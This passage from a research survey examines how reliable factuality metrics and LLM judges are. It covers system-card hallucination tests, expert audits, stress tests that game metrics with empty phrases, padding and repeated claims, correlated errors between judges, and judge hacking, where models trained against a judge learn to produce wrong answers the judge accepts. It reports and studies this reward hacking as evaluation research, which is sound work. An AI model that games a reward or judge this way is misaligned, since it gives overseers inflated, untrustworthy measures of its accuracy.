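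Later cards changed the test without repeating the comparison with people. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), on GPT-5.2, again uses a grader with web access and reports error rates below 1% in five fields, including law and finance, when the model could browse. A grader that wrongly flagged 1% of correct claims would produce a 1% error rate even for a model that made no mistakes. Staff reviewed apparent failures on an image test about self-harm and traced some of them to the grader, but the hallucination section reports no similar review.

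OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) measures errors on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual mistakes. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often because they made more claims. In another test, GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than its predecessor. OpenAI suspects that its process for removing personal details from conversations causes false alarms for fabrication and may affect the two models differently.

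OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) keeps the flagged conversations and adds a second measure of whether the new model repeats the error the user reported. This brings human judgement back into the test. The user had a reason to care about the answer and may know the subject better than a paid annotator, but users can be mistaken and cannot report errors they did not notice. The October update, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also uses flagged conversations for its only hallucination test.

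The hallucination sections of the GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra cards include no figure for agreement with people. The 75% agreement from August 2025 only weakly supports these later results, because OpenAI measured it on ordinary prompts and the flagged conversations are deliberately difficult.

### Experts on research reports

Hiring experts is one remedy for unreliable crowdworkers. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *DeepFact*, using deep research reports, which are long, cited surveys that AI agents write after many searches. They recruited specialists from fields such as public health and control theory, each with at least one first-author, peer-reviewed paper in the area. Each specialist proposed six research questions, received a report on each, and chose the three they felt most confident checking.

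About a quarter of the claims that the specialists checked were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made false claims by altering real sentences from the reports, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification, and modelled these changes on errors they had found in real reports. For true claims, they chose narrow ones that the cited source clearly supported. The specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. They knew that there were hidden tests and that full payment depended on passing them.

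This figure is a better measure of missed errors than of accuracy on ordinary text. Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 were false, so a person who rejected everything would have scored 84%. The specialists judged 87 claims correctly, which means they caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors. Only 27% of the ordinary claims in the test reports were unsupported. If the specialists recognized every true claim and caught 53% of the errors, they would judge about 87% of the ordinary claims correctly. But they would also report that 86% were supported when the real share was 73%, which is a serious fault in a reference for factuality scores.

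Planted errors may be harder or easier to find than natural ones, and experience with early summarization metrics had already shown that artificial errors can be poor imitations. But the researchers checked each planted error by hand, and the specialists reconfirmed the quality of the hidden claims after the study. The specialists also worked more slowly than crowdworkers. The whole project took more than 400 hours for 944 claims, or at least 25 minutes per claim over all rounds and about 17 in the first, when the specialists worked alone.

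Huang and colleagues propose a procedure called audit-then-score, which starts from the experts' labels. An AI agent checks the same claims and, wherever it disagrees with the current label, submits its own verdict with evidence. An auditor compares the two arguments and changes the label only if the agent's is stronger. The procedure then scores the agent against the revised labels, and the next agent starts from those. With the specialists as auditors and three successive agents, accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9%.

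The table shows the first audit, converted from percentages to numbers of hidden claims. The agent in this round used GPT-4.1.

| Expert's first label | Agent's label | Claims | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | All stayed right |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | Expert corrected 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | Expert changed 4 to the wrong label |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | None corrected |

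When auditing the agent's corrections, the specialists accepted most of the valid ones and rejected most of the bad ones. Some of the improvement may come from taking a second look at a difficult claim, with or without the agent's evidence.

The last row includes a count that the studies of GPT-4 and SAFE lacked, the number of claims that both references got wrong. The expert and the agent were both right on 64 claims and both wrong on 16, so they were wrong on a fifth of those 80 claims. The agent was right on 40 of the 63 claims that only one of them got right. Someone who re-examined only those 63 claims and assumed that the rest were correct would put the agent's accuracy at 84% and the expert's at 72%, when the true figures were 73% and 61%. The agent's lead of 12 points would be correct, but both accuracies would be 11 points too high. The hidden claims are mostly deliberate traps,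 so an error rate of a fifth is probably too pessimistic for ordinary biographies, but it makes a tenth look like a reasonable assumption.

Audit-then-score has the same weakness within any one round, because the auditor never sees a mistake that the agent shares with the current label. Huang and colleagues rely on later, stronger agents to challenge such mistakes. The labels may also drift toward the tendencies of the agents that proposed the changes. The team plans a new expert review whenever accumulated changes exceed 5% of the benchmark's verdicts.

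That drift could favour their own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, which served as the agent in the last two rounds. On the finished benchmark, its GPT-4.1 version was 83.4% accurate, compared with 55.9% for SAFE and 52.5% for VeriScore using the same model. The gap of more than 27 points is too large to attribute to drift. Accepting every claim would have scored about 60%, so SAFE, which had beaten annotators on biographies, did worse on research reports than no checking at all. It recognized only 41% of the supported claims because it reads short search extracts, while the evidence for a research claim is often scattered through a full paper.

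The researchers also ran DeepFact-Eval on three older benchmarks and audited the cases where it disagreed with the benchmark labels. The audit raised its estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and from 82.0% to 93.0% on Factcheck-Bench. It could only raise the estimates, because nobody re-examined the cases where DeepFact-Eval matched the label. If 5% of the matching labels on SciFact were wrong, the 94.7% would fall to about 90.5%. The estimates also don't count ambiguous claims as DeepFact-Eval errors, even where the original label is defensible.

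### What a sound reference requires

Validation first requires deciding what evidence the human fact-checkers can use. To test the verifier alone, they should get the same passages it receives, so that any disagreement is about interpretation. They should be free to search as widely as they need when the test covers the whole metric, because failed searches are among the errors it is meant to expose. Comparing people who used Wikipedia with a program that used Google confuses the two tests, since disagreements could come from either the evidence or its interpretation.

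Expertise and time matter more as the claims get harder. An annotator may need only 17 seconds to find a birthplace in an encyclopedia article, but specialists were still unreliable on research claims in their own fields after about 17 minutes of unaided work. Showing them an agent's evidence helped, but it also makes their labels depend on that agent, so the first round of labels should come from people working alone. Hidden claims with known answers can then be used to measure how reliable those people are. Agreement between annotators is not a substitute, because annotators who all miss the same error still agree. The hidden set should include enough true claims to identify annotators who reject too many of them.

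Some claims have no settled answer. Huang and colleagues let people mark a sentence "inconclusive", and a sentence with one inconclusive part gets that label as a whole. If people had to choose between "supported" and "unsupported", such a case would look like a mistake by either the person or the metric, depending on the adjudicator's preference. However, Huang and colleagues merged "inconclusive" with "contradictory" when they scored verifiers, as Song and colleagues had done. Publishing results with and without the inconclusive claims would show how much of a metric's error comes from cases that people could not decide.

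When a metric and an annotator disagree, the adjudicator should not know which verdict came from the metric. Huang and colleagues used blinded relabelling for Factcheck-Bench and ExpertQA, a set of questions and answers from specialists. The results for ExpertQA were less definite because the dataset does not record the reasons for its labels, so an adjudicator could not tell whether an annotator had overlooked something or read the claim differently. A reference that stores the evidence for each label avoids this problem and allows later corrections.

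The adjudicator should also see a random sample of agreed cases, mixed in with the disputed ones. With figures like SAFE's, where 72% of claims are agreed, a 5% error rate among agreed claims affects overall accuracy as much as a 13% error rate among disputed ones. If about 5% of agreed labels are wrong, 200 re-examinations give the most precise estimate when about 113 are used on agreed claims and 87 on disputed ones. The 2026 audit by Amatya and colleagues partly did this by giving two people equal numbers of claims that VeriScore had accepted and rejected.

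Auditing most disputes can work nearly as well as auditing all of them. When Huang and colleagues simulated auditing a random three quarters of the disputes in each round, final accuracy on the hidden claims was 89.5%, compared with 90.9% when all were audited. With a quarter audited, it was 76.2%. The initial labelling, which any expert benchmark needs, took 65.5% of the experts' time, and the three audits took the rest.

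## Ways to raise a score without improving the facts, 2024–2025

Agreement studies compare a metric's ratings of unedited model output with a person's. Several studies from 2024 and 2025 instead edited the text and measured how the score changed. The score should rise when an edit corrects a false statement and stay the same when an edit only rewords a true one. These stress tests depend less on reference labels because researchers don't need to know the right score for a text, only how an edit should change it, if at all. They can also cover text that no model has written yet, which is useful when the score will be used as a reward.

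### Corrections, rewording and empty phrases

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six metrics for summaries in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* QuestEval and SummaC-Conv are the oldest. UniEval is a model trained to score text, while AlignScore and MiniCheck are trained specifically to score text against a source. For the sixth metric, they prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate a summary's consistency with its source.

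They first asked how far surface features could explain the metrics' success. They trained a small neural network to predict human labels from features such as word overlap, then used it to sort other summaries by difficulty. A summary was easy if the network labelled it correctly with reasonable confidence, hard if the network labelled it incorrectly with high confidence, and medium otherwise. All six metrics did best on the easy summaries and worse on the hard ones. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv declined the most, while the newer metrics declined less on the medium summaries.

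Wrong human labels probably account for some of the drop. Suppose 100 of 1,000 summaries have the wrong label, about the rate that *TRUE* found, and the network is right about the actual facts 70% of the time. It will disagree with the label on 340 summaries, and 70 of those labels (21%) will be wrong. The hard group therefore has a higher share of wrong labels than the full set, so even a perfect metric would score worse on it.

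The editing tests avoid this problem. Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries that contained errors, each paired with a version a person had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had GPT-4 reword the summaries without changing the meaning, and added unrelated sentences from the source to summaries that still contained errors.

| Metric | Error corrected by a person | Unrelated source sentence added | Empty phrase in place of the summary |
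|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | No clear rise | No undue rise | No large rise reported |
| SummaC-Conv | No rise | Undue rise | Rise of over 0.2 |
| UniEval | Rise | Undue rise | Rise of over 0.2 |
| AlignScore | Rise | Undue rise | Rise of over 0.2 |
| MiniCheck | Rise | Undue rise | Rise of over 0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | Rise | No undue rise | Almost no change |

Copying a sentence from the source into the text often raised the score as much as correcting the error did. Some increase is correct under the usual definition of precision, the share of sentences that the source supports. If the source supports two of three sentences, adding a copied fourth raises precision from 67% to 75%. Ramprasad and Wallace object that the addition leaves every error in place, so it should not raise the score more than a correction does. Rewording also changed scores that should have stayed the same.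 For example, UniEval and MiniCheck often gave sentences lower scores after they were rewritten with a negation that kept the meaning.

The last column of the table comes from an attempt to game the metrics. Ramprasad and Wallace took the top-scoring fifth of summaries for each metric and looked for word pairs typical of them. This led them to the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary entails information in the document. These phrases alone scored over 0.2 points higher than the real summaries on four of the six metrics. Appending them to a real summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a factual correction. The increases were often larger than the gap between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and small ones such as Mistral-7B.

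If a metric averages sentence scores, the phrase's own high score is enough to explain why appending it raises a summary's score. For example, if the phrase scores 0.2 higher than a one-sentence summary, appending it raises the average by 0.1.

GPT-4o-mini was least affected by these phrases, but it sometimes relied on memorized facts instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with Wikipedia articles altered to contain a false fact. For example, if an altered article changes a scientist's birthplace from Vienna to Oslo, only a summary that gives Oslo is supported. GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported summary higher in 3.1% of such cases, compared with 0.2% when the article was unaltered and the unsupported summary was false. The average gap between its scores for supported and unsupported summaries was also smaller with altered articles. Relying on memory is an error in a metric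 that measures support, though it can help one meant to measure truth. It does the most harm with fiction, recently updated facts and disputed subjects.

No serious summarizer writes "the document discusses" and stops, so one could object that these inputs are unlike the text the metrics were built for. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that developers present these metrics as suitable for any pair of document and summary, so it is unclear which inputs would count as out of distribution. The objection still has some merit for a metric that will only ever score fluent summaries, but little for one used as a reward, because training favors whatever text scores well, however unusual.

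The rewording tests have a different weakness, which is that GPT-4 may have introduced real errors, in which case a lower score was correct. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, applied the same kinds of edit to summaries of stories, court judgments and scientific papers, and checked the edits with an entailment model but not with people. UniEval again failed on negation in all three fields. MiniCheck was stable under most edits but also had trouble with negation, especially in the court judgments.

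Mujahid and colleagues also raised scores without changing the summaries. Their procedure finds the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence and gives them to the metric as evidence. When they also included two sentences on each side of those source sentences, AlignScore's average for the court judgments rose from 0.36 to 0.64. The higher figure may well be more accurate, since a legal argument often runs over several sentences, but the study had no human labels to confirm it.

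### Trivial and repeated claims

A score can also rise when the verifier makes no mistakes. Suppose a biography contains ten claims, five true and five false, and the verifier labels each correctly. The biography's precision is 50%. If the writer adds ten trivial truths, such as "she was a person" and "she had a name", 15 of 20 claims are supported and precision rises to 75%, but all five errors remain.

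| Version of the biography | Supported claims / all claims | Precision | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 / 10 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Two errors corrected | 7 / 10 | 70% | 0.70 |
| Ten trivial truths added | 15 / 20 | 75% | 0.86 |
| One true claim repeated in ten new wordings | 15 / 20 | 75% | 0.86 |

Padding a biography that contains five errors can raise its score more than correcting two of them. FActScore's length penalty doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to answers with fewer than ten claims.

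Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Core*, showed that models can learn to write this way. They wrote a few sample biographies full of trivial facts and a few that repeated easy facts, and had Mistral-7B produce more in each style. They then trained Mistral-7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to answer ordinary requests for biographies in these styles. The table gives the average FActScore in percent, with and without their remedy, also called Core.

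| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4 | 5.4 |

GPT-2's trivial biographies scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary ones. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model has to generate at least one correct fact about a person before it can repeat it. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues took ordinary answers, made about half of the supported claims false, and appended trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted answers scored higher than the originals, but this never happened when Core was used.

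Core selects claims after extraction and before verification. It starts from a list of statements that are almost certainly true of any subject, such as "X is a person" and "X exists". A language model then estimates the probability p of each extracted claim given each of these statements, and the claim's weight is

w = the smallest value of −log p

A claim with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a weight of 3.0. Core picks the set of claims that has the highest total weight without any claim entailing another. "She won a medal in 1909" entails "she won a medal", so Core can keep only one of them. Core also drops any claim that follows from the list of trivial statements. The remaining claims count equally towards precision. If the ten original claims in the example above are informative and distinct, the padded biography's score returns to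 5 out of 10.

The weights also prevent a model from gaining credit by listing alternatives. If a model outputs that a coin landed both heads and tails, an extractor may split this into two claims, one of which must be true. Core instead keeps the combined claim, which is false.

In these tests, Core resisted the two tricks it was designed to resist. Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether it agrees better with people, because they considered human labels of precision too hard to obtain reliably. They tested only how the scores behaved. Core also changes the scores of ordinary text. It lowered Mistral's SAFE score on medical questions from 83.4% to 71.3%, and without human labels it is unclear which figure is more accurate. Jiang and colleagues caution that Core depends on the accuracy of its entailment models and may not stop other kinds of manipulation.

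F1@K does not solve the problem either, because its recall measures coverage only if each supported claim adds a new fact. Song and colleagues define the claims in VeriScore as a set, which rules out exact duplicates, but two wordings of one fact still count as two claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports a plain count of supported claims instead of recall, and that count also rises with repetition.

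The extractor can create repetition even when the writer has not. Annotators in the VeriScore study noticed that SAFE split one statement about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. The last claim implies the other three, so if it is supported, one fact counts four times. Another extracted claim was "3.2 is a number".

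### True claims in a misleading text

Precision also doesn't measure how claims fit together. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) defines misleading content as factually correct content whose implied meaning is false or unsupported. A metric that checks each claim separately can give such text a perfect score.

Chiang and Lee (2024) found in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* that models produce this kind of misleading text even when no one is trying to game a metric. They gave models Wikipedia passages and asked for biographies under names that several people share. One answer said Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both claims, but the first is about a swimmer and the second about an American football figure, so the answer describes no real person.

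Their alternative, D-FActScore, groups the claims that seem to be about one person and checks the whole group against a single Wikipedia page. Human annotators computed both scores for 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore, by people | D-FActScore, by people |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 |
| Tulu-2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama copied more sentences from the passages, whereas Tulu was better at distinguishing people who share a name. Human annotators produced both sets of scores, so an automated version of FActScore could agree with them on every claim and still rank the two models in the wrong order.

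The order of events can also mislead. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a benchmark from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a continuous story in the new order. In one example, a man's violence comes before a break-up in the true version, but the reordered version suggests that the woman's later date with someone else provoked the violence. Annotators checked 200 of the false stories and judged that, at every difficulty level, at least 96% had changed in meaning and at least 98% had kept the original events.

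The measure was the probability that a metric scores a true summary above a false one, where chance is 50%. FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini to verify claims, reached 50.5%. The same model reached 64.2% when it read the whole text and gave a single rating. Splitting the text into claims had removed the information needed to detect the change. Stronger models would probably do better on the whole text, but they could not find a false claim in a list where every claim is true. Zheng and colleagues therefore propose a score that checks the order of events as well as the events themselves, and report that it beats existing claim-based and sentence-based metrics by over 8%.

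FActScore weights all claims equally, which is another weakness that edits can expose. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, had GPT-4o write a one-paragraph answer to each of 6,733 questions, then remove or falsify the most important information in each answer. For a question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, the edit changed "Apache" to "Sioux" and left most of the paragraph intact. They also had GPT-4o label which claims were vital to the question. The table gives percentages for questions with a single correct answer.

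| Measure | Original answer | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Precision of vital claims only | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Answers with any unsupported vital claim | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 |

FActScore fell by 6 points when the main answer was wrong. With about 22 claims in an average answer, that drop equals between one and two more unsupported claims. Removing the key fact had almost no effect on any of the three measures, since precision does not measure missing facts. False answers had a much larger effect on the measures based on vital claims. However, GPT-4o wrote, edited, ranked and checked all the text, and Wanner and colleagues did not test the importance labels against people's judgements.

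### From edited text to trained models

Stress tests reveal two kinds of fault that agreement figures can miss. Some faults, such as a high score for an empty phrase, are too rare in ordinary text to affect average agreement much. Others lie in the definition of the score. A person who checks the padded biography claim by claim will also get 75%, in perfect agreement with the metric.

However, a stress test shows only that a fault exists, and training may never lead a model to exploit it. Ramprasad and Wallace inserted their phrases by hand, and Jiang and colleagues gave their models examples of trivial and repetitive text to imitate. Neither study tested what a model would do if it were trained to raise the score. GRPO can reward a model only for text that it produces. If training covers 80,000 answers and the starting model writes a particular empty phrase once in a million answers, there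 is only about an 8% chance that the phrase ever appears, unless training makes it more common for some other reason. A KL penalty further discourages such unusual text. Padding is a more realistic danger, because models already vary in how many easy facts they include. Training has produced something similar. Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of one trained model's biographies.

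Training can also reveal faults that no one thought to test for. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a model trained with rewards from an LLM judge, which compared the model's answers with reference solutions. The model ended up writing only short openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept rewarding them. The GPT-4o-mini metric that had resisted two empty phrases was a different judge on a different task, but this result is still a reason not to assume that the metric resists empty text in general.

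A more direct test would be to sample many answers from the model about to be trained, pick those the metric scores highest, and have people read them. Ramprasad and Wallace did something like this when they searched top-scoring summaries for common phrases. The test would cover the faults in the metric that are likely to affect training first. It would have to be repeated during training, because a partly trained model writes text that the starting model would almost never produce.

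## Shared errors between automated judges, 2024–2026

A stress test examines one metric at a time. Developers often check a metric's results with a second automated judge instead, as Tian and colleagues did when they had GPT-4 count the errors in FactTune's answers. Agreement between the two judges is weaker evidence of accuracy if they often make the same mistakes.

Suppose two judges label claims as supported or unsupported, and each is wrong on 20% of them. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of claims and both are right on 64%, so they agree on 68%. If they are wrong about exactly the same claims, they agree on every claim and are both wrong on 20%. In general, when each judge is wrong on a share p of claims,

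share on which both are wrong = p² + φ p(1 − p)

where φ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones.

| Two judges | Agree | Both wrong | Agreed labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each wrong on 20%, φ = 0 | 68% | 4% | 5.9% |
| Each wrong on 20%, φ = 0.39 | 80% | 10% | 12.7% |
| Each wrong on 20%, φ = 1 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Each wrong on 11%, φ = 0 | 80% | 1% | 1.5% |

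If two judges are each wrong on 20% of labels, a label they agree on has a 5.9% chance of being wrong when their errors are independent and a 20% chance when their errors coincide. The agreement rate does not show whether the errors are independent. Agreement of 80% can come from these two judges if their errors are correlated, or from two more accurate judges with independent errors. About eight times as many of the agreed labels are wrong in the first case.

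### How often models make the same mistakes

The value of 0.39 is an average that Kohli (2026) measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A verifier does much the same with evidence and a claim. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

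9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

At a correlation of 0.391, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1 / 0.391 = 2.6 independent judges. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine models gave the same label, that label was wrong 9% of the time.

Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagree about, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and to 2.0 on a separate benchmark with fixed right answers. Choosing models from different developers helped little. The average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

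Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices among the wrong options. In a second set, of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Having the same developer raised agreement by only 2 to 7 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more in the first set, where the fitted regression predicts about 74% agreement for two models from different developers that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, because two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as making the same error. Using a different measure, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also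 found that more accurate models make more similar errors, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Replacing a judge with a more accurate one therefore reduces errors but may make the remaining ones more like those of other judges.

Both studies also examined how shared errors affect scores. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. The judging model therefore accepted wrong answers that matched its own and rejected right answers it did not know. As a result, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own developer, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

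Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult exam questions, without an answer key. They measured each model's similarity to each judge on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, using a measure related to Cohen's kappa that adjusts for the accuracy of both. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the models' accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, the largest Qwen2.5 judge marked a small Qwen2.5 model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

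### Sources of shared errors

Two judges may share errors because they come from the same model family, were trained on similar data or favour the same familiar wording. Using the same evidence or checking the same extracted claims can also cause shared errors, even between judges that have nothing else in common.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured the family effect by having models from four families compare pairs of answers to 194 prompts. A judge may often prefer its own family's answers because they are better, so the researchers compared the support that the same answers received from different judges. Each family received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three. Answers from the judge's own family were also more predictable to it, word by word, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by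 61%.

Other results make familiarity a less certain explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers that were similarly predictable to the judge. Among the most predictable answers, judges still clearly favoured their own on a coding benchmark, but only slightly on a medical one. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after controlling for answer quality and judge severity. Wording probably affects a verifier less than a judge that reads whole answers, because claim extraction rewrites the text first.

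A judge can share a background with another model even when their names don't show it. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour models trained on text written by the judge itself, a related model or another member of its family. The same applies to verifiers, so the fast metric that Rajendhran and colleagues trained on VeriScore's labels is a poor check on VeriScore.

Missing evidence can be a major source of shared errors between judges. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, used one model to check 293 claims, first against small collections that contained the annotated evidence and then against full ones, such as 20 million Wikipedia passages. The model's accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower with the full collections. A second judge that read the same passages would lack the same evidence.

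Errors in claim extraction carry over in the same way. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) points out that a faulty split can produce a wrong verdict even if the verifier labels every part correctly. If an extractor turns "nominated for the medal" into "won the medal", two perfect verifiers will both label the claim unsupported, and the answer will lose credit for a true statement.

Some apparent errors by automated judges may instead come from the reference labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automated judge. The possible reasons it lists include unstated conventions in the rating task and disagreement among the human raters.

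### Answers trained to satisfy one judge

The correlations above describe ordinary text. A held-out judge has a harder task when it evaluates text from a model trained to satisfy another judge. Zhou (2026) tested this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, using school mathematics problems whose final answers a program can check. Qwen3-4B wrote several answers to each problem and judged them without an answer key. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted. The format left the model little room to reason, which kept its accuracy at about 20% before and after training.

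Zhou then had other judges mark the same answers. The last column of the table, calculated from the published acceptance rates, shows how much each judge's average score would have risen.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before training | After training | Apparent gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65% | 91% | 20 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 19 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 15 points |
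| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 12 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 5 points |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 44% | 55% | 7 points |

Every judge's scores would have shown an improvement that did not happen. The false gain was smaller for judges from other model families, so switching families helped, although Gemma's scores had less room to rise because it already accepted most wrong answers.

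Correlated errors explain only part of the panel's failure. The three judges unanimously accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. If their errors had been independent, at the same measured rates, these figures would have been 24% and 47%. Training mainly produced wrong answers that each judge was more likely to accept. A correlation measured on the starting model's answers would not have predicted this.

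Adding judges to the reward did not solve the problem either. When Zhou trained a model to satisfy judges from all three families at once, Qwen3-14B, a judge not used in the training, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%. This increase was larger than after training against Qwen3-4B alone.

The conditions were unusually favourable to reward hacking. About 80% of the answers were wrong, and a judge can overestimate accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the model mostly answered correctly, the judge slightly underestimated the model's accuracy. The judges also had no evidence to check answers against, so the results apply more directly to a judge like the GPT-4 error counter in the FactTune study than to a verifier with search results.

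Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar pattern with GRPO. In 12 combinations of model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points, while the judge accepted more answers in all 11 cases where this was recorded. The same training with a reward for correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5 points. Judges of similar size differed greatly in how often they accepted wrong answers. By the end of training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge accepted 47% of the smaller model's wrong answers, a Llama judge 76% and an OLMo judge 89%.

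The effect also occurs in much stronger judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a large one, gpt-oss-120b, and then used the small judges to train other models. Some of these models learned to write responses that gpt-oss-120b scored highly but that were not good. The small judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, which may explain this. But GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training, also preferred one 8-billion-parameter model's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

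A stronger training judge reduces the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared training judges with a panel of stronger models as they checked answers against a list of criteria, or rubric. With the stronger training judge, the panel rejected 15% to 28% of the newly credited criteria, with no upward trend. However, judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments. The panel could not detect this because it applied the same rubric as the training judge.

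### The judges of FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind designed its FACTS Grounding benchmark with judge bias in mind. A model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) and a request, and must answer from the document alone. A judge marks the whole response as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) combined the verdicts of Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The second version, which Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and averages the shares of responses that the two judges accept. The judges also disqualify responses that are too vague to answer the request, so a model cannot raise its score by saying little.

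Cheng and colleagues chose the judges by comparing seven models, most of them with two different prompts, with human ratings of 320 responses. They ranked them by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for grounded responses and the F1 for ungrounded ones. The published rates imply that people found 252 responses grounded and 68 ungrounded, which gives these counts:

| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught, of 68 | Grounded responses rejected, of 252 | Macro-F1 |
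|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 10 | 3 | 56.9 |
| GPT-4o, old prompt | 20 | 29 | 59.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, old prompt | 19 | 54 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 33 | 42 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 46 | 69 | 65.2 |
| Accepting every response | 0 | 0 | 44.1 |

The new judges catch far more ungrounded responses than the old ones, but they are still weak references, with a kappa of only about 0.3 against human ratings. Accuracy would have been a poor basis for choosing judges, because accepting every response would have been right 79% of the time, more often than either new judge. On these 320 responses, the two judges' average score would have been 70%, compared with 79% from human raters.

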